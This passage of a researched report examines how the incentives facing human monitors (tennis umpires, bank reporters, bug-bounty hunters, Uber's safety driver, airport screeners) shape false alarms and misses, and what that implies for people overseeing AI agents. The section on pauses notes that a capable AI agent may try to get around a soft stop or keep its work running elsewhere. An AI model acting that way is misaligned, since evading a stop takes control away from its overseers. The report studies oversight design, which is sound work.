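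The figures also allow a rough estimate of threshold and sensitivity for the closest balls. Officials got about a third of calls on balls landing within 20 mm of the line wrong before review. If equal numbers of these balls landed on each side of the line, their hit rate fell from 75 to 66 percent and their false-alarm rate from about 41 to 37 percent. Their sensitivity (d′) went from about 0.9 to 0.8, a change well within the uncertainty. Their threshold for stopping play moved by about 0.2 standard deviations, from lenient to almost neutral.

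A wish to avoid being overruled would not by itself explain the direction of this shift. An official who minded every reversal equally would have called more close balls out, because players got only 22 percent of wrong "out" calls overturned, compared with 34 percent of wrong "in" calls. If officials minded the two errors equally before review was introduced, they must have disliked a reversed "out" call at least 1.6 times as much as a reversed "in" call. Almog and colleagues suggest that they wanted to avoid the contentious ruling that can follow a reversed "out" call.

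After Hawk-Eye reversed a call, officials also shifted their close calls later in the same match away from that kind of error. They shifted further after a wrong "out" call than after a wrong "in" call, but this comparison is only suggestive because players choose which calls to challenge.

Learning is a serious rival explanation. Before review, umpires called too many close balls out, which fits research on how people misjudge the position of moving objects. Review showed them their mistakes, so they may simply have corrected this bias. Tournaments also did not adopt review at random. When Almog and colleagues compared only tournaments that appeared in both periods, the difference shrank from 14.5 points to 10.2 and was no longer significant. A leading official from that time helped them rule out some other causes by confirming that nobody had told umpires to call more balls in and that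 their training had not changed.

Whether the shift helped a tournament depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Almog and colleagues calculate that if both errors are equally harmful and correcting a call does no harm, review was worth about 32 percent more than someone would have predicted by assuming that officials would call as before. If a wrong "in" call does more than about four times the harm of a wrong "out" call, review was worth less than predicted.

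Major League Baseball introduced a similar system in 2026. The umpire behind home plate judges whether a pitch passed through the strike zone, and the batter, pitcher or catcher can appeal to a camera system. In *When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) analysed 4.1 million calls from twelve seasons. By late August, players had made 8,447 challenges and won 54 percent of them. The boundary at which umpires switched from "ball" to "strike" moved further towards the automated zone than the earlier trend predicted. The sharpness of the boundary, which reflects how well umpires tell the two kinds of pitch apart, stayed on trend.

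When the system overturned a "ball" call, the umpire called a slightly larger zone on that edge for the rest of the game, but the effect disappeared by the start of the next game. The response to overturned "strike" calls went in the opposite direction but was too uncertain to count as a finding. Such a brief adjustment looks more like a reaction to the correction than a lasting improvement in perception. The change over the whole season is harder to interpret because the league also adopted a new definition of the strike zone that year. Umpires may have been following the new definition, avoiding embarrassment, or both. Some did feel exposed. They resented being held to a standard they considered nearly impossible, according to Bleacher Report's *New MLB Rumors Reveal Umps 'Quietly Stewing'* (2026).

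### Banks that pay only for missed reports

US banks must report transfers that look like money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, points out that the government fines a bank for failing to report a transfer that later proves criminal, but not for reporting an innocent one. AmSouth Bank paid $50 million for such failures and Riggs Bank $25 million. A bank's only reason not to report a transfer is therefore the cost of preparing the report, so it should report on very little evidence.

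Banks' needless reports do harm because investigators use reports to decide where to look. A short report can't convey exactly how strongly the bank suspected a transfer, so if a bank reports every transfer, investigators learn no more than if it had reported none.

In Takáts's model, a bank can pay to examine a transfer and receives an imperfect signal about whether it is laundering. The bank then decides whether to report, and the government decides how hard to investigate. If the government uncovers laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. Suppose that 1 percent of transfers are laundering and that the signal is right 90 percent of the time for both kinds of transfer. After a suspicious signal, the chance of laundering is about 8 percent. After a reassuring one, it is about 0.1 percent. A bank will report even a transfer that looks innocent if

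$$\beta_0 \times I_0 \times F > c,$$

where β₀ is the chance of laundering after a reassuring signal (not the threshold β used earlier), I₀ is the chance that the government discovers the truth about an unreported transfer, F is the fine and c is the cost of a report.

Suppose a report costs a bank $50, examining a transfer costs $5, and the chance of discovery is 10 percent. If the fine is below about $11,600, examining transfers costs the bank more than it saves, so the bank neither examines nor reports them. If the fine is between that amount and about $446,000, the bank reports only suspicious transfers, and one report in 12 concerns laundering. Above $446,000, it reports every transfer, and only one report in 100 concerns laundering. As the fine increases, prosecutions therefore rise at first and later fall back to their original level.

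The ceiling also depends on how hard the government investigates. If the chance of discovery rises from 10 to 50 percent, the ceiling drops to about $89,000, and a fine of $200,000 that used to produce informative reports now makes the bank report everything. Takáts concludes that fines should fall when laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will then investigate harder. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States increased both fines and investigation.

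The American figures broadly fit the model. Fines and restitution rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which collects the reports, began fining institutions for failures in reporting in 2002, and its fines grew from $0.1 million that year to $35 million in 2004. The number of reports from banks and similar institutions grew by about 20,000 a year between 1997 and 2000 and by about 45,000 a year between 2001 and 2004. Prosecutions for money laundering fell after peaking in 1999, although estimates of the amount laundered were stable. In 2005 FinCEN warned that institutions were increasingly filing reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious".

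These national totals cover only a few years, and many other things changed in that period. Prosecutors may have turned to other crimes after 2001, and banks may have bought software that made reports cheaper to file. The timing also fits the theory poorly, since prosecutions peaked three years before FinCEN imposed its first fine. Most importantly, the totals don't measure how much investigators learned from each report, which is what the theory is about.

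*The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared the number and quality of Italian banks' reports before and after the authorities inspected them. Banks filed more reports after inspections, especially when the authorities then intervened, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. This is consistent with Takáts's model, in which pressure improves reporting up to a certain level. It suggests that the Italian banks had not reached that level, and that an increase in reports is weak evidence of crying wolf.

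American regulators want to reduce the pressure on banks. In April 2026 FinCEN (2026) proposed new rules for banks' anti-money-laundering programmes. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) reads them as a signal that regulators should focus on significant or systemic failures instead of minor technical ones, which would make an occasional miss less risky for a bank. But the proposal leaves the requirements for suspicious activity reports unchanged, according to the consultancy K2 Integrity, so the only burden of a needless report would presumably still be the work of filing it. The rules were still a proposal in October, when Haque (2026), in *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform*, described a debate over whether they would make supervision smarter or merely weaker.

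### Bounties for software bugs

Banks report too much when misses are expensive. Outsiders who look for security flaws in software can also have an incentive to report too much, because many software projects offer bug bounties, which pay for each genuine flaw and usually charge nothing for a mistaken report. The project's developers have to investigate every report.

The developers of curl, a widely used free program for transferring files, offered a bounty for reports of security vulnerabilities from April 2019 to 31 January 2026. Curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, called ending the bounty an attempt to reduce "terror reporting" (Stenberg (2026), in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*). He told The Stack that it had helped find about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and had paid out over $100,000, or roughly $1,150 for each. The project's page on HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes,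 shows a much smaller total of $16,300.

Until recently, the work of writing a report acted as a penalty for false alarms. If a reporter values the time a report takes at $100 and the reward is $1,150, the report is worth sending only if the flaw has more than about a 9 percent chance of being real. If an AI system can write a plausible report in a minute and the reporter's cost falls to $1, that threshold falls by a factor of 100, to about 0.1 percent, even though the bounty and the penalty in its rules haven't changed.

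The project gave a similar explanation, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*: the prospect of payment created "too strong incentives" to invent flaws dishonestly. But AI also helped honest reporters. According to Tsai's *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections. A rule rejecting all AI-assisted reports would have excluded those too.

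The developers had also tried to deter false alarms by threatening to ban and publicly ridicule people who wasted their time. Stenberg later said that bans did little because anyone could open a new account the next day. Ridicule has a similar weakness, because anonymous reporters are more likely to send careless reports but have less to fear from it than professionals with reputations to protect.

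The project still accepts reports. According to CoClaw, a website that has followed the story, the project returned to HackerOne in February 2026 without a bounty. Ending the payments removes the reward both for a careless report that happens to be right and for a week of careful work. Whether the project gains depends on whether the money mainly attracted careless or careful reporters. A change in the reports since January could not show whether ending the payments helped, because the project also changed its reporting channel and reporters' AI tools improved over the same months.

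### The one-second wait in Uber's test car

Bounty hunters who raise false alarms waste other people's time, but a car that brakes hard for an imaginary obstacle can cause a crash. Uber engineers designed an automated test car with that danger in mind. On the evening of 18 March 2018, the car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated and reported its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

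Either the software or the operator in the driver's seat could have stopped the car. Uber restricted when the software could brake hard because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. Whenever a situation called for hard braking, the software waited one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. The operator could take over during that second, but the car gave her no warning. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after the wait, the car would brake hard. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of an impact.

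Needless braking was a reasonable concern. Between September 2016 and March 2018, other vehicles rear-ended Uber's test cars 25 times while the cars were driving themselves. The NTSB accepted that a brief delay before braking could make technical sense in a system under development, but found that not braking hard when a crash was unavoidable had increased the risk.

The NTSB's reconstruction shows how little time the design left.

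| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The road straightens, and an attentive driver would be able to see her |
| 2.5 | Volvo's own collision warning would have sounded if Uber had not switched it off |
| 1.2 | The software registers an emergency and begins its one-second wait |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
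| 0.2 | The wait ends and the alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer away |

The wait probably made less difference than it seems to, because Uber had also limited how abruptly the car could brake. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had started to brake within that limit 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have hit the woman at 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. The software had already lost most of the available time because it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, discarded the record of her movement each time, and had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

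Volvo's emergency braking would have made a much larger difference. In Volvo's simulations, it avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had switched it off because the radars in Volvo's and Uber's systems could interfere with each other and the brakes might have received conflicting commands. Concern about false alarms therefore explains only part of the car's failure to stop.

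The operator was responsible for the rest. She had to watch the road with her hands above the steering wheel and her foot above the brake, and record unusual events on a tablet. Until about five months before the crash, Uber had assigned a second employee to record these events. The NTSB found that the operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip and that she was looking down for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

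Her threshold for intervening can't explain this, because she wasn't watching the road. The case is an example of unobserved effort, although Uber could have observed it. Cameras filmed the operators, and using a phone while driving was grounds for dismissal, but managers rarely checked the recordings. Over about ten months, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode, and at the end of 2017 Uber had rewarded her for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. As long as nothing happened, an operator's record would have been the same whether she spent those trips watching the road or watching television.

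The NTSB named the safety driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors. Visual Expert, a website on human factors in accidents, criticizes the NTSB for leaving the automated system, including its delay meant to reduce false alarms, out of the contributing factors. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much an employer can expect of a person monitoring a system that rarely requires intervention.

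When Uber resumed testing, it removed the one-second wait, kept Volvo's systems on, put a second person back in the car and installed a camera that alerts operators when they look away. It reported no increase in false alarms without the wait. The original fear of false alarms may have been exaggerated, but the cars now drove at no more than 25 mph instead of 45 and used newer software, so the result doesn't show that the wait was unnecessary at the higher speed.

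### Blame, reputation and errors that nobody sees

The tennis officials earned no more for one kind of correct call than for another. The authorities graded them as before and left Hawk-Eye's results out of the assessments for the first couple of years. The officials' threshold still moved by about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly as far as people moved theirs in Zheng and colleagues' dots task when one answer paid three times as much as the other. If the change was a response to public correction and not just to better feedback, then embarrassment and argument, which laboratory payoff tables leave out, had about the same effect as a threefold difference in pay.

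Blame also depends on who finds out about an error. Takáts mentions that a bank once wrongly reported Bob Dole, the former presidential candidate, for money laundering, and newspapers covered the story. Most customers whom a bank reports needlessly are not famous, and their cases cause the bank no trouble, whereas a missed case that ends in a prosecution can cost it millions and damage its reputation. At Uber, the tablet recorded a needless intervention at once, but nobody was likely to examine any record of inattention until somebody died. An employer can therefore change a monitor's incentives, without changing her pay, by making one kind of error easier to see.

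In most institutions, however, nobody knows how many errors monitors make. Tennis is unusual because cameras recorded the right answer even for unchallenged calls. Banks and regulators don't know how much money laundering goes undetected, and curl's developers don't know how many flaws remain unreported. Without those numbers, researchers can't calculate a hit rate, so they can't tell whether a monitor has become stricter, less perceptive or less attentive.

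Even the tennis data can't show whether officials changed their calls out of embarrassment or because they learned from their errors, since Hawk-Eye corrected them in front of the crowd. A sports league could test this by showing some officials their errors in private after each match and correcting others in public. If both groups' calls shifted equally, learning would be the better explanation. If only the publicly corrected officials' calls shifted, the audience would be the cause.

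## Ways of paying and judging human overseers

Most employers have to decide how to pay and judge monitors while knowing about only some of the monitors' mistakes.

### Pay for each outcome

The most direct way to pay overseers is to reward hits and penalize false alarms, ideally in the same ratio as the employer's own gains and losses. This is useful when nobody can count misses. If misses and correct rejections both pay nothing, the employer only has to check whether there was a real problem at each stop, as the drug company does by checking the vials. But without a count of misses, the employer can't tell whether the payments are working.

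People who oversee AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, are harder to score. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they need to supervise agents during the task. But a supervisor who stops an agent partway through may prevent the harm that would have shown she was right, leaving a reviewer with only an unfinished task to judge.

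Suppose the operator on the filling line earns $10 for a hit and loses $2 for a false alarm, but reviewers recognise only half of her correct stops and record the rest as false alarms. Stopping a faulty line then earns her $4 on average instead of $10. The fault probability at which she should stop the line rises from 17 to 33 percent, and her hit rate falls from 63 to 45 percent. Raising the reward to $22 would restore the original threshold. If reviewers recognised fewer than one correct stop in six, the original payments would give her no reason to stop the line. An employer could sometimes find out whether a stop was correct by letting a copy of the stopped agent continue in a simulation, but that adds to the cost of every stop.

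The laboratory evidence suggests that monitors will respond to such payments in the right direction but too weakly. They may respond a little more if they see the payments just before deciding. The penalty also has to stay within the range that makes looking worthwhile.

### Planted faults

An employer can estimate the hit rate by planting artificial faults and counting how many the monitor catches. Airports do this with threat image projection (TIP), in which an X-ray machine adds a recorded image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain that the screener sees a message when she has caught a planted threat, missed one, or raised an alarm for a bag without one. Many countries require TIP, and screeners whose monthly performance falls below a set standard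 must attend remedial training, according to Becker and colleagues.

According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, TIP makes threats more common, gives screeners feedback that real threats are too rare to provide, and records how well they do. More frequent threats should counter the low-prevalence effect, and feedback may improve motivation. It is less certain that TIP helps screeners find more real bombs, because planted targets mainly help people find similar targets. Becker and colleagues describe a direct benefit at checkpoints only as a possibility.

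Planted threats are a poor measure of an individual screener's performance unless she sees many of them. Suppose a screener finds 80 percent of planted threats on average, sees 30 a month, and has to find at least 70 percent each month. She would fall below the standard by chance in about one month in 16, and over a year she would more likely than not have to attend remedial training at least once.

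Screeners might also learn to recognise the planted images. *Examining Threat Image Projection Artifacts and Related Issues* (2018) points out that TIP works only if screeners can't find these images by visual traces of their insertion, such as a pale halo, edges or resolution that don't match the rest of the bag, or an object of the wrong size. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, participants judged about two thirds of the images realistic. The researchers concluded that TIP still serves its purpose but needs fewer artifacts. If a screener always spotted the unrealistic third and found 60 percent of the others, her TIP score would be 73 percent, although she would find only 60 percent of real threats.

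Keeping planted threats realistic takes continuing work. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* reports that the company has supported the British system for more than 20 years. QinetiQ maintains the set of threat items and reviews the images that other companies make from them.

A standard based only on detecting planted threats also rewards suspicion, because screeners can meet it by flagging more bags. Software from Rapiscan, an X-ray machine maker, lets supervisors compare screeners by hits, misses and alarms on bags with no planted threat. Some of those alarms may be for real threats, so supervisors should count an alarm as false only if a search found nothing.

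Planted faults also make faults seem more common than they are, which can make a monitor too quick to raise an alarm. Suppose 1 percent of periods on the drug line contain a real fault and the company plants faults in another 4 percent, using software that cancels the stop when the operator catches one. If her payoffs have the company's nine-to-one ratio, her best threshold for stopping the line is a score of 63.7. The best threshold for the company, which cares only about real faults, is 72.0. Over 1,000 periods, her lower threshold would catch about 7 of the 10 real faults instead of 4, but it would produce about 80 false alarms instead of 13. The extra false alarms would cost the company about $39,000 more than it would save from the extra faults caught.

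Multiplying the penalty for a false alarm by about five would cancel this effect for an operator who responds perfectly to her pay. Real operators usually respond too little to the cost of a miss, so some of their shift towards leniency may correct an existing error.

Even when overseers can't tell planted faults from real ones, the test covers only the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, and the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information rather than inserted a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, and nobody knows how closely the planted errors resemble those in real papers.

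AI companies could test their own staff in this way. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) urges them to measure how reliably human reviewers catch problems in AI agents' work, since automated monitors now do most of the reviewing and sometimes fail. As of November 2026, no company had published such a test.

### Paying for stated probabilities

A person with a stop button must judge both how likely a fault is and whether that likelihood justifies stopping. Her employer can instead ask her only for the probability and set the threshold itself. On the drug line, the company would stop production whenever the operator reported more than a 10 percent chance of a fault. She would no longer have to weigh a recall against lost production, and the company could change the threshold without changing her pay.

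Her pay then has to make honest reports the most profitable. A quadratic scoring rule does this by paying

$$1 - (r - x)^2,$$

where r is the probability she reports and x is 1 if there was a fault and 0 if there wasn't. If she really believes the probability is q, her expected deduction is

$$q(1-r)^2 + (1-q)r^2 = q(1-q) + (r-q)^2.$$

Her report affects only the last term, which is zero when r equals q and positive otherwise. She therefore earns the most on average by reporting honestly, although a monitor who dislikes risk may move her reports towards 50 percent.

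But the reward for honesty is small when faults are rare. If the operator believes the probability is 10 percent and reports 1 percent, she loses 0.09², or 0.0081 on a scale from 0 to 1. If a perfect score paid $10, that would be about 8 cents. She would lose the same amount by reporting 59 percent when she believed 50 percent, even though that error would not change the company's decision to stop. A logarithmic rule penalizes understatement of small probabilities more heavily, but if she reported zero and a fault occurred, the penalty would be infinite.

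The reward for effort is also small. With faults in 5 percent of periods and a d′ of 2, an operator who reads every score and reports honestly does only about 0.0155 better per period than one who always reports 5 percent. If reading the score takes $1 worth of effort, the payment for a perfect score has to be about $65 to make reading worthwhile. She would then collect about $62 a period, nearly all of which she could have earned without looking. With faults in 0.1 percent of periods, the payment for a perfect score would have to be about $30,000.

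The company could pay only for the improvement over a constant report of 5 percent, which would lower her average pay to about $1 a period. But she would then owe about $16 each time she reported 50 percent and the line was sound. Planting faults would be more practical because it would raise the reward for looking, and the company could correct her reports for the known share of planted faults.

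The rule also assumes that the operator doesn't care what the company does with her report. Suppose she believes the probability of a fault is 11 percent, and a needless stop would bother her as much as losing $30. Reporting 9 percent keeps the line running and lowers her expected score by 0.0004, which is worth less than half a cent if a perfect score pays $10. The company would have to relieve her of the trouble that follows a stop, or at least keep its threshold secret. It also needs to learn whether each scored period contained a fault. It could check and score only a random sample of periods, if it paid enough for those to make up for the unscored ones.

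The evidence on whether monitors can report usable probabilities is indirect and not very encouraging. In Locke and colleagues' study, payoffs shifted participants' confidence ratings. In a user study in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A company that acted on stated confidence might therefore change how often it stops a system by redesigning the screen. It could correct for this by comparing operators' reports with how often faults occurred. If faults turned up in 20 percent of the periods that an operator rated at 10 percent, the company could treat her 10 percent as 20 percent. It would need roughly a hundred reports at that level to be reasonably sure of the difference.

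### Flat pay and protection for good-faith stops

Results depend partly on luck. When a fault is exactly 10 percent likely, the drug company does as well by stopping the line as by letting it run, but nine in ten such stops are false alarms. An operator paid by results loses money on most of these stops. An employer could instead pay her a flat wage and have reviewers judge whether her decisions were reasonable given the evidence she had at the time. It could also promise not to punish anyone for a needless stop made in good faith.

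This design suits work in which a monitor makes one serious decision a year, because a single outcome reveals very little about her judgment. It also removes the incentive to invent faults for a bonus and reduces the fear of blame that makes people wait for more evidence.

Reviewers who know how a case ended may judge the overseer's decision by its result. Sterz and colleagues mention this hindsight bias among the biases that oversight rules would need to take into account. The employer can hide outcomes from reviewers to avoid this. It should also have them review decisions to let the system run, since otherwise only overseers who stop it have to explain themselves. Sterz and colleagues suggest that having to explain decisions can make overseers more attentive.

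Under flat pay, effort depends heavily on whether the work seems worth doing. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked computer scientists and psychologists to check an AI system's grades for 82 student answers in 20 minutes, about 15 seconds each. Many checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or focus on borderline cases. They also wanted a clear role and a meaningful part in the grading. The workshops did not compare ways of paying people, so they can't show whether a better job would make up for the lack of a bonus.

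The main objection to flat pay is that monitors may make less effort. A monitor who barely looked can often write a plausible explanation afterwards, so reviewers need a record of her attention, such as which files she opened, and they have to check it. Uber, for example, recorded its test drivers but rarely watched the recordings.

Monitors may stop the system needlessly if they face no consequences for false alarms but are still blamed for misses. An employer might therefore protect them from discipline and lost pay but still ask for a short written reason for each stop.

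Protecting people from blame may not be enough to make them act. *The Law of Stop* describes an accident at a station near Boston in February 2026, when a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use without permission. A transit employee eventually stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later. Nobody knows whether riders held back because they feared blame, didn't notice the button or expected someone else to act, and protection for good-faith stops addresses only the first of these.

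### Pauses and second opinions

An employer can also make false alarms cheaper by giving the monitor something less drastic than a full stop. Suppose the drug company lets the operator pause the line for $200 while a colleague looks at separate evidence. The colleague recognises 84 percent of faults and wrongly confirms 16 percent of false alarms, and the company follows the colleague's opinion. A full stop still costs $1,000 and a miss $10,000. If the probability of a fault is q, the expected cost of a pause is

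$$200 + q\,(0.84 \times 1{,}000 + 0.16 \times 10{,}000) + (1-q)(0.16 \times 1{,}000) = 360 + 2{,}280q.$$

Pausing costs less than letting the line run (10,000q) when q is above about 5 percent, and less than an immediate full stop when q is below about 28 percent. The operator should therefore pause at scores between 59.6 and 70.0 and stop at once above that. The table compares this policy with a single threshold of 63.7 when 5 percent of periods are faulty.

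| | Full stop only | With pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty periods that end in a full stop | 73% | 79% |
| Sound periods that end in a full stop | 8.5% | 4.6% |
| Sound periods with a pause | None | 14.5% |
| Cost per 1,000 periods | $250,000 | $217,000 |

A colleague's second opinion helps the company catch more faults with fewer needless stops because it adds evidence. Most of this benefit would disappear if the colleague looked at the same score on the same screen as the first person.

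Second opinions can also weaken responsibility. When Gaube and colleagues applied their oversight framework to hiring, they found a risk that each of two designated overseers would leave the problem to the other. If pausing has no downside for the monitor, she may refer every doubtful case to a colleague. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that a surge of flagged actions could greatly increase the time reviewers need to deal with them.

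Some systems don't have a safe intermediate state. *The Law of Stop* notes that abruptly shutting down a process plant can cause the chemical release the shutdown was meant to prevent, so operators have to follow a sequence. For AI agents, the paper distinguishes soft stops, which cut an agent's permissions or access to tools, from hard stops, which revoke its identity and authorizations. A soft stop is less disruptive if the agent was behaving properly. But a capable agent may try to get around the restriction, and stopping it in one place may leave its work running elsewhere.

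No study described here has tested whether people intervene earlier when they can choose a pause. The theory predicts that they will, but experiments on under-adjustment suggest that they may change their behavior less than the savings justify.

### What current rules and frameworks ask for

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires some of the tools for these designs. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, as amended to 27 July 2026, providers of high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. They must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, and interrupt the system so that it comes "to a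 halt in a safe state".

The article also requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before a company or authority acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The check guards against acting wrongly on the system's output, but it doesn't reduce what an overseer stands to lose by stopping the system.

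These requirements do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use by then generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards could add detail, but most are unfinished. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline.

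Article 14 covers what overseers are able to do, such as stopping a system, but not how employers should pay or judge them for doing it. An employer could provide a working stop button and still deduct pay for every needless stop, though a severe penalty might conflict with the Act's separate requirement to give overseers authority and support.

Sterz and colleagues identify much the same gap. Of their four conditions for effective oversight, only fitting intentions has hardly any counterpart in Article 14. They add that the Act's large fines encourage compliance. But those fines fall on companies, so they affect an individual overseer only through how her employer treats her. Sterz and colleagues say that motivation helps an overseer keep the right intentions, and they recommend jobs with variety, autonomy and feedback, but they do not propose a way of paying overseers.

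Gaube and colleagues also include motivation in their framework and list willingness to act among the conditions for successful intervention. They provide a template for organisations to record their overseers' skills, authority, goals and duties, including decision thresholds. The template has no entry for pay or appraisal. It covers an overseer's intentions but not what she gains or loses by acting on them, although an organisation could easily add a table of the four outcomes.

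Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which THE Journal reported on in September 2026, requires the company's own models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules. These requirements don't settle how an employer should treat a person who stops a model.

Other rules are mostly less specific than the EU's. *The Law of Stop* surveys 40 laws, frameworks and company policies on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when the system may resume. An overseer who stops a system needs that evidence to show she had good reason, whether her employer pays her by results or reviews her reasoning.
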